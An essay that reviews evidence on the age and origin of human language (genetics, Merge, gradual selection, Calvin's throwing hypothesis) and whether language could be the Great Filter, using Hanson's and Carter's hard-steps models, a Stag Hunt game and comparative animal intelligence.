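Every human population has language, and a child from any of them can learn any language. The simplest explanation is that the capacity already existed before the populations separated. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, used this reasoning to set a minimum age for the capacity. They combined 15 genetic studies of early human populations, which point to a first major split about 135,000 years ago, and inferred that the capacity was present by then. However, the early populations did not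 stay completely apart, so the capacity could have arisen later and spread through interbreeding. It could also be much older than the split, since the method gives only a minimum age.

Some researchers prefer a date close to that minimum. *The mystery of language evolution* argues for this from archaeology. Stone tools go back about 2.5 million years but improved only occasionally for most of that time, and engraved or decorated objects appear well after the first *Homo sapiens*. If language brings constant innovation, it should be about as recent as those objects. But its effects may have been slow to appear, since small, scattered groups can talk for a very long time without inventing much, and they may carve in wood, which rarely survives. An even later date, about 40,000 years ago, is based on the sudden richness of art in Europe. But *What is human language, when did it evolve* points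 out that people had already left Africa by about 70,000 years ago, and their descendants all have language.

Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue in *On the antiquity of language* that something like modern language is much older, about half a million years old, and that Neanderthals inherited it from the ancestor they shared with us. The Atapuerca hyoids and the shared FOXP2 changes fit this well, but neither is close to proof, since an animal could have both and still lack syntax.

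An early origin would weaken the idea that language arose by a sudden accident. It would give selection several hundred thousand more years to act, and it would separate language from the burst of art that seemed to need a sudden cause. Language would also have come before the last changes to the human throat, so those changes could not have been preconditions for it. But a shared origin would still mean that language evolved only once on Earth.

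### One mutation, many, or none for language

What had to evolve depends on how much of language is innate. Noam Chomsky, the linguist whose theory Webb follows, argues that children are born with a faculty dedicated to language. Children soon master complicated rules, even though the speech they hear is full of hesitations and unfinished sentences, and adults seldom correct their grammar. They also have to start young. Calvin (1994), in *The Emergence of Intelligence*, retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who had not encountered fluent sign language by the age of 11. Joseph could sort and use objects, but he seemed unable to plan or hold an abstract idea in mind.

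The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that AI language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules. Critics reply that the models train on far more words than a child ever hears, so their success does not show that a child could learn language without an innate faculty. If Piantadosi is right, language required fewer new adaptations and should be easier to evolve.

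Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick propose that the essential part of the language faculty arose in one step. They reduce syntax to a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into a new unit. Because Merge can apply to its own results, it produces recursion. In their view, Merge could not have existed in partial form, so there were no intermediate stages for selection to favour. They suggest that a small change in the brain gave Merge to one individual, that it helped that individual think, and that communication came later. Poliva, in *From Mimicry to Language*, describes a related proposal as controversial. That proposal holds that grammar brought no advantage of its own and that the mutation affected a mechanism for navigation, social life or arithmetic.

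Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom made the classic case for the gradual view in 1990. They argued that grammar is a complex structure well suited to communication, as the eye is to seeing, and that natural selection is the only known explanation for such structures. Partial grammars do seem to be useful. A tourist who knows a few dozen words and no word endings can still buy lunch. A speaker who can embed one phrase in another, but not three, can say nearly everything that comes up in everyday conversation. That seems a good answer to the objection about half of Merge, since a rule may be all-or-nothing in its formal definition while the ability to use it grows with memory and practice.

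Calvin's own theory is that language began as a by-product of throwing and hammering. These movements can take less than a fifth of a second, which is too short for the brain to correct them midway, so the brain has to plan the whole sequence of muscle movements in advance. When the distance to a target doubles, a thrower has only an eighth as much time in which to let go and still hit it. Averaging the signals of many neurons reduces timing errors only by the square root of their number, so eight times the precision takes 64 times as many neurons. Calvin suggests that this planning machinery could also arrange sounds and words.

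He has some evidence for the connection. Stroke patients who lose language often also have trouble with unfamiliar sequences of hand and arm movements. Electrical stimulation during brain surgery has shown that a region at the centre of the language areas helps to produce sequences of mouth movements, including ones unrelated to speech. These findings are good evidence that language and movement sequences share some brain machinery, but they don't show that throwing came first.

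Calvin's theory is the closest of the three to Webb's premise because it explains language as a side effect. But the theory doesn't imply that language is rare. If evolving skilled hands tends to produce a brain that can handle syntax, toolmaking species should be more likely than others to develop language.

### Testing the single mutation

Under the single-mutation account, the mutation could have been lost by chance even if it was useful, because any new mutation starts in a single individual, who may die young or have no children. In a large population, a mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. If the advantage is 1%, the probability is about 2%, so the mutation would have to arise about 50 times, on average, before it took hold.

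Bart de Boer and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language in 2020, in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They combined the probability that a mutation of a given benefit arises with the probability that it then spreads through a population the size of early humanity's. A mutation with a huge benefit is much more likely to spread once it exists, but it is also much less likely to arise, and the second effect outweighs the first. In the most probable history, a moderate number of mutations accumulated, each with a moderate benefit. They also assumed that a mutation's benefit did not depend on how many other people had it. This assumption favors the single-mutation account, because the first person with a new way of speaking would have nobody to use it with.

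Their result compares one route to language with another, so we can't infer from it how often language evolves. Even if language depended on a single mutation, it wouldn't necessarily be rare enough to explain the Fermi paradox. A particular one-letter change in human DNA occurs roughly once in 80 million copies of the genome. A population of 10,000 breeding adults carries 20,000 copies, so it would see that change about once every 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. If the change brought a 1% advantage and had to arise 50 times before it spread, the average wait would be about 5 million years. That is far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, but very short compared with the billions of years for which a planet may be habitable. For language to be rare across the galaxy, either the mutation would have to be far less likely than this, or the kind of brain in which it was useful would have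 to be very rare.

### Many parts and long odds

Most of this evidence suggests that the capacity for language has several parts with separate histories: vocal control that depends on the brain, a vocal tract partly reshaped by diet, many genes with small effects, and grammar. *What enables human language?*, a 2025 review in *Science* by Inbal Arnon and colleagues, likewise treats language as a combination of biological and cultural components. Culture can account for some of what a theory of pure genetic luck attributes to mutation, because each generation of learners can make a language more regular without genetic change.

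A trait with many parts is unlikely to evolve when those parts are useless until all of them are in place. Eyes have many parts too, but they have evolved many times because a poor eye is better than none and each improvement helps immediately.

Prokopenko and colleagues think language has a problem of this kind, because symbols and the ability to interpret them are each useless without the other. Both therefore have to develop together, along with feedback that keeps them matched. Evidence from the bonobo Kanzi suggests that this problem is less severe than it sounds. According to Calvin, Kanzi understood unfamiliar requests, such as one to fetch a red ball from the office, about as well as a child of two and a half, although he could not construct such sentences himself. If human ancestors were like him, the first speakers to combine words in new ways already had listeners who could work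 out what they meant. However, Kanzi struggled with phrases inside phrases, so listeners may not have been ready for recursion.

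## Evidence from mathematical models of improbable steps

Fossils and genes are evidence of how language evolved on Earth, but not of how often it would evolve elsewhere. A few physicists, economists and biologists have studied that question by considering when the main steps in the history of life happened and how much time is available for them on a planet.

### Language in the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the apparent deadness of the universe. Among a billion trillion or so visible stars, none seems to have produced a civilization that spread widely enough for us to notice. From this, Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, infers that at least one step between dead matter and such a civilization is extremely improbable. He calls whatever is responsible the Great Filter and lists nine steps where it might lie:

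1. The right star system
2. A molecule that can reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonization

Language has no step of its own here and presumably belongs with "tool-using animals with big brains". Hanson later suggests that the most recent hard step may have been a language step. He estimates about nine hard steps in the history of life, and adds two other hurdles: finding the right planet and surviving our own technology. The filter would be large enough if each of the eleven had about a 1% chance, since 100¹¹ is 10²², more than the number of visible stars. Language would then cut the number of candidate planets by a factor of about 100, but to explain the Fermi paradox by itself, it would have to cut them by a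 factor of about 100 billion. Hanson adds that the filter need not be spread evenly, so language could account for a larger share, but he gives no specific reason to think it does.

In 2008, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson gave language a more prominent place by taking his hard steps from a well-known list of major evolutionary transitions, which ends with the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Daniel Mills and colleagues object in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the list catalogues changes in how life stores and passes on information, not the steps that intelligence requires. Biologists have also since narrowed the list to cases in which independent organisms merge into a larger one, which excludes language. Mills and colleagues' table of eight published sets of hard steps has no row for language. It combines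 "human intelligence", "civilization" and similar entries under *Homo sapiens*, which appears in all eight sets. This agreement about humans is not evidence that language in particular was the obstacle.

### How long hard steps take

The physicist Brandon Carter started this line of work in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers has no obvious connection with the time a star takes to burn its fuel, so Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if the two were about equal. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter therefore thought that it usually needs much more, so that most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to produce them after much of the available time has gone.

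A hard step is one that will probably not happen in the time available. Carter's example, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), is throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

Hanson uses locks to illustrate a surprising consequence of the model. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. He will almost never open all five, but when he does, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other, and about 0.24 hours are left over.

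A hard step succeeds at a constant rate *f* per year, which is lower for harder steps. Its probability of success within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ft*), which is close to *ft* when *ft* is small. Among planets where all *n* hard steps succeed, in order, within a habitable time *T*, every timetable that fits into *T* is equally likely. The wait for each step, and the time left over at the end, therefore average *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard each step is. The timing of a step can suggest whether it was hard, but it can't distinguish odds of one in a thousand from odds of one in a trillion.

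The chance of completing all *n* steps rises as time to the power of *n*, so with five steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times as likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule to predict when civilizations appear.

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, and estimated that there were one or two hard steps. Later models give complex life only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Since the last of *n* steps should come, on average, after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable time, 1.0 billion years would suggest four or five steps, and 1.9 billion two or three. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) concludes that a longer habitable future implies fewer hard steps, but points out that even one could be improbable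 enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

### Language came soon after large brains

In August 1996, Eric Watt Forste suggested on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for futurists, that humans had passed through most of the filter during the ice ages, when their brains became verbal. Hanson (1996) disagreed in a message also titled *The Great Filter*. Crediting a member called Nicholas, he argued that a very hard step such as language was unlikely to have come so soon after the large brains that made it possible, unless a very unusual environment was involved.

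Hanson put no number on this, but one can be calculated from the model. The probability that a particular wait is no longer than *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)^*n*. With five hard steps and 5.5 billion habitable years, the average wait is about 900 million years, and the probability of a wait of 5 million years or less is about 0.5%. Doubling the number of steps raises that probability only to 0.9%.

If language was easy to evolve, a short wait is unsurprising. Suppose the average wait was 5 million years, roughly the earlier estimate for a single useful mutation to arise and take hold. The probability of a wait of 5 million years or less would then be 63%, about 140 times the probability under the hard-steps model. Someone could still think language improbable after seeing this evidence, but only if they had very strong independent reasons.

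The model already accounts for the observer selection effect because it includes only planets where every step succeeded. Even on those planets, a hard step usually takes hundreds of millions of years, so the effect doesn't remove the problem.

Whether Watson's language step has plausible timing for a hard step depends largely on when the wait for it began. Mills and colleagues find that the five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are roughly 0.5 to 1.4 billion years apart. The timing looks reasonable if the wait began with the first animals, more than 500 million years before *Homo sapiens*, but much too quick if it began with large brains.

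Webb doubts that science is the obstacle because short delays don't matter on a cosmic scale. By the same reasoning, he should doubt that language is the obstacle, since five million years is only about 0.05% of the age of the Galaxy.

Hanson later applied the argument to intelligence as a whole. In *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human-level intelligence appeared soon after big brains, and that big brains are likely given enough time and social life. He concludes that intelligence is not a big part of the Great Filter.

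### Older brains and single chances

In his 1996 message, Hanson also suggests how language could still depend on a hard step. The step could have been a much older change in mammal brains that took a long time to show its effects. In his 1998 essay, he describes this as a potential for language that mammals acquired and birds did not, and that went unused until brains grew large enough.

Forste (1996), in *The Great Filter*, concluded from this that the case for language as the filter would be stronger if apes and whales also use language. Signs of language in other animals usually count against Webb's argument, but not if the species inherited it from a common ancestor, since the hard step would then have happened only once. Forste's follow-up, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), suggests that most large-brained mammals already have the machinery for concepts, and that humans added the ability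 to use sounds to change the concepts in others' heads.

Hanson proposed a test of whether the change in mammal brains was a hard step. It was not if, without mammals, birds could have reached something like our position within 100 million years of the dinosaurs dying out. Evidence collected in *Children of time*, by Giovanni Mussini, supports this possibility. Crows and parrots match apes in relative brain size, and crows do about as well as apes in many tests of reasoning. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and pass on the designs. This shows that birds can evolve ape-like intelligence, though not that they could evolve language. The attempt to rescue the language hypothesis may therefore work, but it shifts the improbability from language to a change in the brain that nobody has identified. Forste noticed this difficulty himself, and complained that he kept wanting to place the filter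 at whichever step was least understood.

Another possibility is that a lineage cannot keep trying for language. Hanson's 1998 essay separates "trial and error" steps, where failure today barely affects the chance of success tomorrow, from "discrete" steps, which succeed within a short time or never. *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?* (Hanson, 2020) calls these "try-try" and "try-once" steps. Forming around a suitable star is a try-once step, because a planet forms only once. If each clever lineage gets one brief chance at language, those that succeed will do so soon after their brains grow, however small the chance, and the 0.5% figure would not apply.

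But a planet has many lineages, so language could still evolve in elephants even if crows had missed their only chance. Mussini estimates that clever, social, tool-using animals have existed for about 100 million years out of a possible 1.3 billion. If language were a rare accident, equally likely at any time in those 1.3 billion years, the probability of it evolving in the first 100 million would be about 8%. The probability would be lower if clever lineages become more common later. This is evidence against the proposal, but much weaker than the original objection.

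### Symbols, listeners and the Stag Hunt

Prokopenko and colleagues make the fullest recent case for a language filter. They argue that the origin of the genetic code and the origin of language are the two events that dominate the path to a technological society. Carter originally proposed a similar pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

Both events involve a circular dependence. Genes carry the instructions for making proteins and for the machinery a cell needs to read those instructions. Words and listeners depend on each other in the same way. In the paper's notation, a code *C* produces an interpreter, *I* = *f*(*C*), and the interpreter helps to maintain the code, *C* = *g*(*I*). A population has to reach a pair of code and interpreter that keeps reproducing itself.

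Prokopenko and colleagues then treat communication as a game. A speaker would find it easiest to use one signal for everything, while a listener would prefer a separate signal for each thing. A workable language is a compromise between the two, and a group has to settle on the same one out of a vast number of possibilities. It may instead end up with several incompatible sets of signals.

A second game, the Stag Hunt, models cooperation. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who tries it alone gets 0, and one who hunts hares always gets 3. If a fraction *p* of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter with a random partner gets 4*p* on average, while a hare hunter gets 3. Stag hunting therefore spreads only when more than 75% of the population already does it, and dies out below that.

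This game has a tipping point on its own, but the argument about language depends on coupling it with the signalling game. Suppose the hunt also fails unless the partners understand each other, which happens with probability *q*. A stag hunter then gets 4*pq* on average, so cooperation is the better choice only if *pq* is above 0.75. If 80% of a group cooperate and 80% of signals are understood, *pq* is only 0.64, which is too low. The signals are also worth learning only if enough others cooperate.

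When two quantities depend on each other like this, their balance point can be a saddle. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling down the ridge from either side heads towards the pass, but the slightest push sends it into one of the valleys. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that many lineages approach the saddle and pick up language-like features, as birds and whales have, but then settle into a simpler system that works well enough. They also call the Stag Hunt's balance point a saddle, which is accurate when two separate populations play the game.

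This also gives proponents an answer to the timing objection. Complex language is much like a try-once step, because a lineage has to evolve it before becoming committed to another way of communicating. In the few histories where complex language evolves, it can therefore evolve early.

The paper presents all this as a conjecture. It has no simulation or estimate of how often a lineage would get through, so it can't be compared with the odds Webb's proposal requires. A saddle doesn't imply rarity either. Prokopenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of starting points leading to each outcome, not the existence of the saddle, determines whether the Stag Hunt favours cooperation.

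Small groups can also pass a tipping point by chance. In the simple Stag Hunt, if each member of a band of ten has a 20% chance of trying cooperation, at least eight will try it together about once in 13,000 attempts. Among a thousand bands making one attempt per generation, this would happen about every 13 generations. Language surely requires more than eight people willing to cooperate, but a convincing model would have to show why so many small groups fail for so long.

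The authors suggest a test. Human languages seem to be close to the best compromise between effort and clarity, and the authors expect that animal communication systems are not. Confirming this would help show where language begins, but not how many lineages develop it.

### Perhaps no step was hard

Mills and colleagues question whether the history of life includes any hard steps. A change can look unique because other lineages that made it have died out, or because the first lineage to make it kept others from making it. The organelles that plants and algae use for photosynthesis descend from captured bacteria, and biologists long treated that capture as a single event. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had separately captured bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years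 ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

If the steps were not hard, something else must explain why humans evolved so late. Mills and colleagues suggest that each step became possible only once the environment was right. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so it has been fit for humans for about 9% of the Earth's history. This is a good explanation for the absence of language 2 billion years ago, but it does not explain why language took several hundred million years to evolve after there was enough oxygen.

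Mussini's explanation covers that later period. He finds that intelligence, social life, tool use and culture came together at least eight times, all within roughly the last 100 million years. This happened in octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. He doubts that climate was the cause, partly because parrots seem to have become intelligent in the tropics before the global cooling that supposedly favoured big brains.

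Mussini thinks the growing diversity of life is a better explanation. If relative brain size varies randomly but cannot fall below zero, the largest value will tend to rise, and will rise faster if the number of lineages is growing. A 1983 analysis of fossil and living animals, which Mussini reproduces, implies that the maximum has doubled about every 50 million years. On this view, human-like intelligence becomes more likely as life diversifies, and most planets with animals will eventually produce it. Mussini accepts that language looks unique to humans, but he estimates that the whole change from the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals to modern humans took 10,000 to 100,000 years, compared with hundreds of millions or billions of years between the major transitions.

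Eight origins are good evidence that clever animals are not especially rare on planets like Earth, but weaker evidence about language, since seven of the eight lineages still lack it. The argument from speed repeats the timing objection and has the same weakness if language is a try-once step. Mussini and Mills also disagree about what determined the pace. Mussini argues that the supply of new species mattered more than the environment over the last 540 million years, although the environment could still have controlled the earlier steps.

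If Mills and colleagues are right that none of the evolutionary steps leading to humans was improbable, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Astronomers have seen none, but they have searched very little of the sky, as Mills and colleagues point out.

### A filter in the past

If language is the Great Filter, humanity has already passed it. Hanson argues that the filter's position affects our prospects. If nearly all the improbability lies in steps our ancestors took, the lack of evidence for aliens is not a bad sign for our future. If those steps were easy, something such as nuclear war or ecological collapse probably stops civilizations like ours from spreading. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of aliens would be bad news.

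If language is the filter, different discoveries should worry us. Fossil microbes on Mars that had evolved independently would suggest that life starts easily, and therefore that the filter is not the origin of life, a step we have already passed. But anyone who thinks that language is the filter can already accept that life is common, and needn't be alarmed even by a planet with many clever animals. A radio signal would be more worrying, because it would suggest that others had also evolved language or something equally powerful.

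The reassurance also depends on how improbable language is. If it cuts the number of candidate planets by only a factor of 100, most of the filter is somewhere else, and some of it could be ahead of us. Hanson warns that even a step that succeeds once per galaxy would not be enough, because it would not explain why nobody has arrived from another galaxy.

Astronomers may be able to narrow the possibilities by measuring the atmospheres of distant planets. If oxygen produced by life is common, the origin of life and photosynthesis can't account for much of the filter. Most of it would have to lie in complex cells, animals, intelligence, language or the future. Atmospheres would provide little evidence for choosing between the last few, since a planet of hunter-gatherers with language would look much the same from Earth as a planet of apes without it.
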